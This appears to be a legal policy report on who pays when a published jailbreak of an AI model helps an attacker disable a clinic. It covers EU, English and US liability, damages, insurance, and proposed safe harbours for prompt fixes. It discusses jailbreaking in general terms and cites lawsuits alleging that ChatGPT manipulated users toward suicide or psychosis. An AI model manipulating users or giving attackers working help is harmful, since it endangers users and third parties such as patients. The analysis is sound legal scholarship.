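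The new rules apply only to products placed on the market, meaning first supplied in the EU, after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May changed the date from 9 December.) A model like Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, therefore probably stays under the 1985 rules. That exemption shouldn't last long in practice, because developers often replace their leading models, and the directive's recitals (the numbered explanations in its preamble) treat a substantial software update as a new release. Suppose, then, that the clinic's developer launches its model in January 2027.

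### Which countries are ready

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve others had prepared drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known public progress.

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed Germany's new product liability law in October and that it applies to apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December. Austria will miss the deadline. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that no government bill had reached the Austrian parliament five days beforehand.

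Missing the deadline for putting the directive into national law matters because EU law doesn't let one private party enforce a directive directly against another. A patient in Vienna would have to sue under the existing Austrian statute, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording allows. The patient might also be able to sue the Austrian state for the difference in compensation.

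### A hosted model is a product

The directive's definition of a product includes software, and recital 13 extends this to software people use through the cloud. The same recital treats AI providers as manufacturers. OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service is therefore unlikely to succeed in Europe, although American courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot is a product.

The developer's best remaining argument is that information is not a product, which recital 13 also confirms. The EU's Court of Justice applied that idea under the old directive in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The American mushroom case reached much the same result.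 The clinic's developer could say that its model also only supplied text.

The patient should answer that the complaint is about a safeguard, which is software, and that the safeguard failed. That seems the better reading, since recital 13 excludes the content of files such as e-books but not programs that generate answers. No court appears to have decided the point.

Open-weight models are harder to classify. The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model online is probably exempt. A company that gives its model away to attract customers to its paid services may not be, because supplying software for free can still be a commercial activity. Some "open" models also have licences that restrict how they may be used, so they might not count as open-source.

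### The test of defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect, or that EU or national law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use, and any relevant safety requirements, among them cybersecurity requirements that affect safety.

Under recital 30, the standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, so the buyers' preference for fewer refusals doesn't set it. That helps the patient, who had no dealings with the developer. Warnings don't help the developer much, because under recital 31 they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice that jailbreaks happen would therefore not be enough.

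The wording on foreseeable use is less favourable to the patient. Recital 31 includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as that resulting from a machine operator's loss of concentration or the behaviour of children. Recital 46 limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", and breaking into a clinic's network is predictable but unlawful.

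A developer would rely heavily on that word "lawful". There are three reasons to doubt that it decides the case:

- The word appears only in a recital. Recitals help judges interpret a directive but cannot override its articles, and Article 7 has no such limit.
- Recital 46 explains when a court should presume a defect from an obvious malfunction, such as an exploding bottle. It does not set out the general test of defect.
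- Recital 55 deals with a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability in a product. Most people who do that are breaking the law, and the recital still keeps the manufacturer fully liable if the vulnerability made the product less safe than the public is entitled to expect.

Recital 55 is the part of the directive that comes closest to covering a published jailbreak, but it doesn't fit perfectly. Its drafters probably had in mind cases like a burglar hacking a smart lock, where an intruder interferes with a product that its owner uses lawfully. In the clinic case, the intruder is the user. It is also unsettled whether a jailbreak is a "cybersecurity vulnerability" or simply a model producing improper output on request. The patient's reading looks stronger overall, but confirming it may take a ruling from the Court of Justice.

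### What control after launch changes

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. A developer might argue that its safeguards were adequate at release and that the defect arose only when someone later published a jailbreak.

Article 11(2) removes that defence when the defect comes from a lack of software updates "necessary to maintain safety" and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through somebody else, as a developer that runs the model on its own servers plainly can. Control also affects the date on which a court assesses safety, because Article 7 refers to the moment when the product left the manufacturer's control. The model was still under the manufacturer's control on day 6 of the clinic case, so the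 court can consider it as it was then, with a public jailbreak still working.

Recital 51 adds that the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. The distinction is somewhat artificial for developers, who must pay if someone is hurt for lack of a fix, even though nobody can order them to issue one.

A court can hear about the fix on day 12 and draw conclusions from the ten days it took, because the directive contains no rule like the American one that can keep a repair out of evidence. But the fix doesn't prove the patient's case, because under Article 7(3) a later update is not by itself a reason to call the earlier version defective.

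These rules are much less demanding for open-weight models because recital 51 excludes liability where installing an update is beyond the manufacturer's control. Anyone who removes a model's safeguards and supplies the result commercially may become its manufacturer under Article 8(2). That rule could apply to a business selling "uncensored" versions of open models, but it would not apply to an anonymous hobbyist.

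### Defects nobody could have discovered

Under the development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, either when it placed the product on the market or while it kept control of it. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, not what the company knew, so a developer can't use the defence just because its safety team overlooked that knowledge.

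The word "accessible" gives developers a little room to use the defence. In a 1997 case about Britain's version of it, the Court of Justice's adviser, Advocate General Tesauro, imagined a researcher in Manchuria who publishes in Chinese in a local journal that doesn't circulate outside the region. He thought it would be unfair to expect a European manufacturer to know about that research. A jailbreak posted on a forum with forty readers is comparable. A jailbreak that thousands of people shared on X is clearly accessible, and once the developer received the report on day 2, it could not plausibly claim that the weakness was undiscoverable.

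If an attack before day 0 used a technique that nobody had described, the developer could argue that the weakness was unknown to science. But the attacker had evidently discovered it without any special access. Courts have also read the defence narrowly when the general danger was familiar. In 1995 Germany's highest civil court refused it to a drinks company after a mineral-water bottle with a hairline crack exploded and hurt a child. The company could not find every crack, but it knew that bottles could have them. Developers likewise know that their models have undiscovered jailbreaks. If other courts follow the German one, the defence will give developers very little protection.

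Countries can also restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

### If every model can be jailbroken

The developer's most serious argument is about the test of defect. Even developers doubt that any model can resist every jailbreak. They argue that nobody is entitled to expect the impossible, so a model that can be jailbroken is not defective, just as we don't call all locks defective even though any lock can be picked.

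The best authority against this is *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case on the same test in the 1985 directive. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for much of the period no test could detect it. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, and that whether the blood service could have avoided the risk was irrelevant. He also rejected the development risk defence because the danger was known.

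There are good reasons not to apply that reasoning literally, which would make every jailbreak that hurts somebody a defect. Burton accepted that the public's knowledge of a risk could matter, and jailbroken chatbots are widely reported, whereas the patients in the blood case had not been told of the risk. Later English judges have also been more sympathetic to manufacturers. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), a case about metal hip replacements, the High Court held that a judge may consider a product's benefits and whether anyone could have avoided the danger. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere in Europe.

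The developer's argument that every model has some jailbreak also does not show that people must accept this particular one. FAR.AI found some models far harder to break than others. Under Article 7(3), a better product's existence alone does not prove a defect, but it is hard to see why the public should expect only the standard of the worst product on the market.

A sensible court would probably hold that a general susceptibility to jailbreaks is not a defect, but that a working jailbreak can be one if it is public, has been reported and is still unblocked several days later. The number of days is a matter of judgement and should depend on what the model can do. In 2015, the Court of Justice held that patients could expect particularly high safety from pacemakers because a failure could kill them. The same reasoning suggests that people can expect more safety from a model that can help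 somebody disable a hospital than from one that can only produce offensive text.

### Proof and the attacker's crime

The patient still has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways.

Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. American lawyers are used to this, but European courts have traditionally required much less disclosure. According to Reed Smith, Belgium's government accepts that the rule goes beyond the country's existing procedure. A defendant may have to create new documents, such as a timeline of who read the report. If the defendant fails to disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

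Two other presumptions deal with causation. One applies when the defect is established and the injury is of a kind "typically consistent with" it. The other applies when technical or scientific complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. Recital 48 gives AI as an example and doesn't require claimants to explain how the system works internally. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for this second presumption, but it is unclear whether that wording is compatible with the directive.

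These rules could help the patient who had a 40% chance of being saved by a filter and would normally recover nothing in an American court. If a European court applied the presumption for typical injuries, the developer would have to prove that the attack would have succeeded anyway, and on the same figures there is a 60% chance that it would have. That might be enough in a country that decides cases on the balance of probabilities, but probably not in Germany, where judges expect something much closer to certainty. The presumption would be hard to get, however, because Recital 47 bases it mainly on similar cases, and there are none yet for jailbreaks. There is another presumption for complex cases, but it requires a "likely" link, and 40% may not qualify.

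The attacker's crime is much less of an obstacle to the patient's claim than it would be in America. Under Article 13(1), a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when somebody else's act also contributed to the damage. The clinic's neglect doesn't reduce the patient's award either, because only the fault of the injured person, or of somebody for whom that person is responsible, can reduce it. The developer can still deny that the defect was a cause at all, for example by arguing that the attacker would otherwise have used another model.

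### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates developers but gives injured people no right to compensation. However, a breach of one of its mandatory safety requirements can create a presumption of defect if the requirement was meant to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

Article 3(13) of the AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside an AI system's intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". Jailbreaking fits this definition because it is contrary to the intended purpose and predictable. The definition also leaves out the troublesome word "lawful". A patient could cite it to show how EU lawmakers normally understand misuse, although it formally applies only within the Act.

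The Act uses the definition mainly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as AI for screening job applicants or AI inside medical devices. Providers of these systems must assess the risks of foreseeable misuse. Under Article 15, the systems must also be accurate and robust, and must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use or output by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article treats inputs designed to make a model make a mistake as a cybersecurity matter, which supports the view that a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

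But a general-purpose chatbot isn't normally a high-risk system, so the clinic's developer probably had no duty under Article 15. The timetable also makes such a duty unlikely. Most high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

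The duties already in force are those for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to fine developers for breaching them a year later. Under Article 55, developers of the most powerful models must carry out adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity. "Systemic" refers to large-scale harm, so a court might decide that the article was not meant to protect a single patient.

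A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 names cyberattacks among the risks that developers must manage, and asks for safeguards robust enough to withstand jailbreaking, given how the developer releases the model. It doesn't appear to set any deadline for fixing a particular jailbreak. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Breaking it doesn't trigger the presumption of defect, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue that the public had no right to expect the safeguards the company had promised.

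### The clinic under the directive

The patient would probably win in Germany if the jailbreak gave the attacker real help. The injury is personal, the model is a product, and the developer controlled it throughout. On day 6 the model had a public, reported weakness that the developer could have blocked. The patient could still lose if a court reads "lawful" strictly, or if the developer proves the attacker would have managed without that help.

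| Question | United States | Under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Is a hosted model a product? | Unsettled | Yes |
| When does the court judge its safety? | Perhaps only at launch | For as long as the developer controls it |
| Can a careful developer be liable? | Not in negligence, and seldom for its design | Yes |
| Can the attacker's crime reduce the award? | In some states | No |
| Who proves what a fix would have achieved? | Usually the patient | The patient, unless the court presumes the link |

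Most of these differences exist because European lawmakers wrote rules for software, while American judges are adapting rules for machines and medicines. The third, however, reflects a disagreement about who should pay for accidents that nobody could reasonably have prevented. If the stranger had attacked an hour after the post, an American jury would very likely find that the developer had not been careless. Under the directive, responding quickly is not in itself a defence. The developer would have to persuade the court that the public can't expect a model to be safe from a technique that is one hour old. I expect many judges would accept that argument, but the directive doesn't guarantee it.

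The clinic itself cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and excludes property used exclusively for work, professional data and purely financial losses. The clinic would need a negligence claim under national law. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that lawmakers are split over whether to bring the rules back.

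### English law

England still applies the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the old European directive into effect. Its test of defect is nearly the same: whether a product has the safety that "persons generally are entitled to expect". The blood and hip cases would therefore be directly relevant. But the Act covers "goods", and it is doubtful that a model people use through a website qualifies. Courts applying the Act also generally judge a product as it was when the producer supplied it, and the Act has no rule about missing updates. The clinic's patient would therefore have a weak claim under it.

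Negligence is more promising but still difficult, because English law doesn't normally hold people liable for a stranger's deliberate wrongdoing. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals got into an empty cinema and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, partly because nobody had told it about earlier attempts to start fires there. A developer that received a report on day 2 is in a worse position than that owner, because it had been warned and its own servers supplied the help.

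The Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, took on a review of product liability in 2025, partly because of software and AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of senior judges and lawyers, consulted in early 2026 on a draft statement about liability for AI harms. The draft starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be liable, so any liability has to fall on a person or company under ordinary rules such as negligence. Courts may follow such a statement but don't have to.

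Unlike the rest of the UK, Northern Ireland also has to implement the new directive by 9 December, as CMS's *Transposition Time* explains. A patient in Belfast could therefore have a much stronger claim than one in Liverpool.

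## What liability could cost and who would bear it

A patient who wins a lawsuit must still collect the damages. The amount depends mostly on the injury and on how the developer responded to any warnings, and contracts or insurance may shift part of it to another party. No jailbreak case appears to have produced a verdict or a published settlement, so pending suits against AI developers are the closest guide.

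### Who is suing, and over what

OpenAI faced dozens of private suits by June 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), and seven families had sued over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Many of the other suits concern harm to the user. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that brings such cases, announced three more in October. One alleges that ChatGPT led Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15, unprompted into conversations that convinced him death was freedom. The plaintiffs in the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of manipulation left them psychotic. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a suit by a pastor who blames the chatbot's medical advice for a delay in treatment that ended in a massive pulmonary embolism.

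State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026, accusing them of hiding serious risks and suppressing internal warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). In October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), these suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, which forbids a company to sell a dangerous product and lie about it. A group of 42 states, led by New York, is investigating the company.

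For a report about jailbreaks, the useful way to sort these cases is by how the safeguards allegedly failed.

| How the safeguards allegedly failed | Examples |
|---|---|
| The model caused harm in ordinary conversation, with no workaround | The Habib, Hill and Works suits; the pastor; the Florida State University suits |
| The user talked the model round | *Raine* |
| Somebody defeated the safeguards with a published jailbreak | None known |

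The state suits mostly belong in the first row, although the complaints also call some guardrails easy to circumvent.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks, and cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in them. The third row is more likely to be empty because victims of such attacks don't know whom to sue than because published jailbreaks are harmless. Adam Raine's parents could read his conversations with ChatGPT, but a hacked clinic may never learn that the attacker used a model.

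Any prediction about the clinic case has to rest on analogy, because there is no settlement figure to start from and no ruling on a missed fix. The pending cases could overstate or understate what a developer would owe. Juries may feel more anger at a company whose chatbot encouraged a child's suicide than at one that a hacker outwitted. But the first jailbreak case to reach a jury might involve a report that sat unread for a month, and lawyers would then cite it against developers who had behaved far better.

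A state could also sue before any injured person does. In a consumer protection suit, an attorney general could argue that a company advertised strong safeguards while knowing that a public jailbreak defeated them. Depending on the statute, the state might not have to prove that the jailbreak hurt anyone.

### What drives the sum

Physical injury usually produces the largest claim per person. If the clinic's patient recovered fully after a week, the claim might be worth tens of thousands of dollars. A patient with permanent brain damage could claim decades of care and lost wages, which can total many millions. The total also depends on the number of victims. If the same jailbreak disabled 1,000 clinics and one patient at each had a $2 million claim, the developer would face $2 billion in claims, though each patient would still have to prove causation.

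Courts can also award punitive damages, depending on the developer's state of mind. California requires clear and convincing proof of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. If the developer is a company, the plaintiff generally has to prove this of an officer, a director or a manager with real authority over policy. A report that nobody opened probably wouldn't meet that standard, but it might be met if a safety director read the report, rated the jailbreak critical and postponed the fix until after a product launch.

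*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) shows how much such evidence can increase an award. A Ford Pinto caught fire when another car hit it from behind, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw survived with severe burns. The evidence suggested that Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the fuel tank was vulnerable and had decided against inexpensive fixes. The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld that amount.

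The US Supreme Court has since tightened the limits on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the compensation is $2 million, the practical ceiling on punitive damages is about $18 million, and some states set lower caps.

Civil penalties are calculated differently, because a state can claim one for every violation. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. State law allows at most $5,000 per violation, so the figure implies at least 75,000 violations. In August, a judge ordered another $567 million in relief. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes the case as the template for the October suits, and reports that Meta may pay up to $18 billion to settle the wider litigation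 that attorneys general began in 2023.

Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) puts the maximum penalty in the OpenAI suits at $50,000 per violation. The total would depend on whether a court counts each misleading web page as a violation or each customer who read it. Florida's attorney general, whose state is suing OpenAI, estimated "potentially up to billions of dollars" at a press conference, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. The clinic's patient would normally receive none of this money.

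The last limit is what the developer can pay. A company can't lose more than it has, so beyond a certain size of disaster the threat of a lawsuit stops growing. If *p* is the chance of a disaster, *L* the loss and *A* the company's assets and insurance, then the company expects to pay:

p × min(L, A)

A hypothetical developer has $100 billion available to pay damages and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss to society is $1 billion, but the developer's expected bill is only $100 million, so a company that considered only its own costs would spend too little on prevention. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Dean Ball doubts that real managers respond fully even to their own company's expected costs, arguing that they tend to put such extreme costs out of mind.

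### Defences that could end the case early

A developer would rather win before discovery than argue about damages, and could try to do so by invoking Section 230. That law protects an online service only from claims over information someone else provides, and it treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as a provider of it. In the clinic case, the attacker wrote the prompt but the developer's model generated the answer, so the defence looks weak on the statute's wording. No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a language model's output.

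Both sides can cite recent cases about social media. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old died after trying a dangerous challenge from a video that TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. The Fourth Circuit gave Facebook's recommendations more protection in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025). A model that composes a new answer does much more than recommend someone else's video, so the patient could win even under much of the Fourth Circuit's reasoning.

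But a developer that loses Section 230 protection because the model's answer is the developer's own speech can turn to the First Amendment. It could cite *Rice*, the hitman manual case, to argue that if a publisher who merely foresees that criminals will use a book is generally protected, a model's developer should be too. The patient can reply that the model gave one person working help with one job rather than publishing to the world, and that the suit challenges the safeguard that should have blocked that help.

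That reply is reasonable but not certain to succeed. A demand for age checks, as in *Garcia*, has little to do with what a chatbot says, but a demand to block attack code concerns the content of its answers. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, notes that courts in the social media suits have refused to treat the First Amendment as a complete bar to claims over missing warnings. Allowing a claim over a missing filter would go a step further than those rulings.

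Limits on which types of harm the law covers may defeat more claims than either defence. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed addiction claims in *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a suit over online gambling, because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury. Arnold & Porter expects AI companies to use the decision. It would threaten claims for purely psychological or financial harm, including the clinic's if it had lost only revenue, but would not affect a patient's claim for bodily injury.

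### Dividing the bill between the attacker, the developer and the clinic

In most states, a jury divides responsibility by percentage. The attacker deserves the largest share but will probably never pay it, and states disagree about who should bear that loss.

In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar and 5% on the victim. Under a rule California voters approved in 1986, a defendant can be required to pay all of the economic loss, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. The appeals court applied the rule even though the attacker had acted deliberately.

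Florida's Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), after a gunman shot a man in a Wal-Mart parking lot. The court did not let the negligent defendants reduce their share of the damages by assigning fault to the gunman, because they had a duty to protect customers from such attacks. Florida's legislature changed the rule for property owners in 2023, but the court's reasoning would help the clinic's patient, because a safeguard is meant to stop attackers. Similarly, under the Restatement's volume on apportionment, a party that failed to guard against a specific crime is also liable for the criminal's share.

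Suppose the patient's damages are $2 million, of which $800,000 is economic loss, and a jury assigns 20% of the fault to the developer, 10% to the clinic and 70% to the attacker, who cannot be found.

| Rule | Most the developer could have to pay | Total the patient can collect |
|---|---|---|
| Each party pays only its own share | $400,000 | $600,000 |
| California's mixed rule | $1.04 million | $1.16 million |
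| The jury ignores the attacker, as in *Merrill Crossings* | $1.33 million | $2 million |

The developer owes more than three times as much in the last row as in the first, even though the findings of fact are the same. Under the California rule, a developer that paid all the economic loss could ask the clinic to contribute.

A recent ruling supports treating the attacker as the main wrongdoer. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit said a person, not an AI agent, is the one "accessing" a computer under federal hacking law. Identifying that person can be hard when an agent acts on its own initiative. It is easy in the clinic case, where a stranger chose the target, but that doesn't settle what the developer owes in negligence.

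### The business in the middle

Many people use a model through another company's product. If the stranger had used a coding assistant that a small firm built on the developer's model, the patient could sue the firm as well. The firm might have switched off a safeguard or ignored warnings about the account. It might also have done nothing wrong except trust the developer. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) finds few precedents on how to split responsibility between the firm and the developer.

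When a business is held liable for misuse of an AI model, its contract with the developer will often leave it bearing most of the loss. Anthropic's terms for Claude, as quoted in Seampoint's *The AI Liability Squeeze*, offer the service "as is" and disclaim any promise of accuracy. *AI Insurance Problem*, a post on an investors' forum and so not strong authority, says the four major AI vendors cap their liability at 12 months of fees. If a small firm paid $60,000 a year for the model and lost a $2 million judgment, such a cap would limit its recovery from the developer to $60,000. Larger customers can sometimes negotiate an indemnity, which is a promise by the developer to cover their losses. But a business may also have promised to indemnify the developer against claims that the business's own users cause.

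None of these contract terms binds the patient, who never agreed to them. They determine who bears the loss after the patient has been paid, but a thinly funded firm with a bad contract could go bankrupt before the patient receives the money.

### Insurance

Liability insurance would normally cover much of a judgment, but insurers are withdrawing from this risk. Since January 2026, according to the same forum post, standard wording from the insurance data company Verisk has let insurers exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability policies, and at least six large insurers have filed their own exclusions. The insurer Mosaic has declined to cover risks from models like ChatGPT, whose outputs it calls "a black box", according to a press report reproduced in beSpacific's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*.

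Those exclusions could affect people who have never bought an AI product. If the patient sues the clinic for neglecting its security, the clinic's insurer may argue that an injury from an AI-assisted attack arose out of generative AI and is therefore excluded. The outcome depends on the policy's exact wording, so the clinic should check it before a claim arises.

Insurers worry more about many claims at once than about one large claim. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at a single company. They can't price thousands of simultaneous claims from a failure in a widely used model. A universal jailbreak of a popular model is that kind of failure, because every attacker can use it in the same week.

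Insurers' withdrawal can leave claims unpaid, and it also removes a party with a reason to demand precautions. LawAI compares AI developers to homeowners, who underinvest in fireproofing because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours. A company that insures the whole street captures much of that benefit, so it has a reason to insist on fireproofing. An insurer that covered several developers would likewise want each to warn the others about a jailbreak that works on their models too. It could also require a staffed reporting channel as a condition of cover. Insured developers would still have some incentive of their own to take care, because California, for one, doesn't allow companies to insure against punitive damages.

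### Laws and bills that would change the exposure

California's AB 316 took effect in January 2026. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a suit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault, so the Act changes little in the clinic case, where the developer's argument is about what a human attacker did.

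| Proposal | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (federal) | Classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue | Introduced September 2025, not passed |
| Hawley–Murphy bill (federal) | Make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, in civil and criminal law | Introduced by October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (federal) | Make it easier for third parties to sue developers | Draft, October 2026 |
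| Great American AI Act (federal) | Bar state laws aimed at AI model development for three years | Draft, June 2026 |
| Senate duty-of-care bill (federal) | Require reasonable precautions and override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Limit developers' liability for mass harm | Does not appear to have passed |

Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

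The AI LEAD Act would help the patient most directly. It would settle whether a model is a product and, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, bar arguments based on Section 230. It would also shift losses towards developers. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business that built on the model could ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer was available and solvent. A later Senate proposal goes further. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes claims for purely financial harm, which could let the clinic recover its lost income. The proposal would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability.

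The two bills from October 2026 respond to AI agents that broke into other people's systems. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, and *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft. Both bills focus on agents, so they might not cover a case in which a person merely asked a chatbot for attack code. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Hawley disagrees with much of his party and the White House. Administration figures such as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent prefer to rely on existing liability law, which would leave the patient in roughly the same position as the courts do.

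Pre-emption, where federal law displaces state law, is the larger threat to the patient, because negligence and product liability are state law. Whether a federal law would bar the patient's claims depends on its wording. The Great American AI Act would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Negligence law applies to everybody, so it doesn't obviously target AI development. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Senate draft would override state AI laws while imposing a federal duty of care. If the override reached ordinary tort claims and only the government could enforce the federal duty, the patient would have no claim under either. The Supreme Court has already held, in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), that a federal statute on medical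 devices barred the state-law claims of a patient after a heart catheter burst inside him.

SB 3444 concerns mass harm, so it would not affect a claim by a single injured patient. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI at first supported the bill, while a spokesperson for Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The objection has force, since developers already escape part of the cost of a very large disaster because they can't pay all of it, and a statutory limit would let them escape more.

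### A safe harbour for prompt fixes

A narrower idea is to protect developers that fix reported jailbreaks on time. Senator Cynthia Lummis has already proposed a similar conditional protection in Congress. Her bill offered developers immunity when licensed professionals used their products, but only if the developers published a model card and key design details, according to PYMNTS. In Hyperdimensional, Ball suggests a broader protection that would shield any company from lawsuits if it met industry best practice. A company that preferred its own methods could still sell its product, but without that protection.

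The best argument for protecting developers that fix reported jailbreaks quickly is that the present rules give them a reason to avoid reports. A report creates evidence that the developer knew of the problem, so a developer that fears lawsuits may be slow to read it. Under a safe harbour, a developer would be protected if it fixed the problem within a set time after the report, so it would want reports to arrive early and would keep careful records of each fix. Those records would also show courts and the public how long fixes take, which no developer now publishes. Developers could plan and insure for a known deadline more easily than for a jury's later view of what was reasonable.

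The patient's objection is that somebody still has to pay the hospital bill. A reader of Ball's essay made a similar point about his other proposal, under which AI companies would share risk with customers by contract. An injured stranger would have no such contract. Negligence law already protects a developer that responds with reasonable care, so full immunity would matter most to a developer that met the deadline but was still careless.

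Developers may also treat a deadline as a target and use all the time it allows. Suppose the law allowed 14 days from the report. The clinic's developer, which took ten, would be immune even if it had a tested filter on day 3 and left it unused. With a three-day limit, it would have missed the deadline and lost its protection on day 5. No single deadline suits both a trivial jailbreak and one that criminals are using on hospitals, so the limit would have to vary with severity, and someone other than the developer would have to grade that severity. The law would also need to specify whether blocking only the exact words of a post counts as a fix.

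A limited version looks better than immunity. A developer that met the deadline and took reasonable steps in the meantime could be exempt from punitive damages and civil penalties but still owe ordinary compensation if a jury found it careless. The patient could still recover medical bills and lost wages. The exemption would also remove much of developers' fear of knowing too much, which comes largely from punitive damages. It would not help developers of open-weight models, who can't meet any deadline for copies they no longer control.
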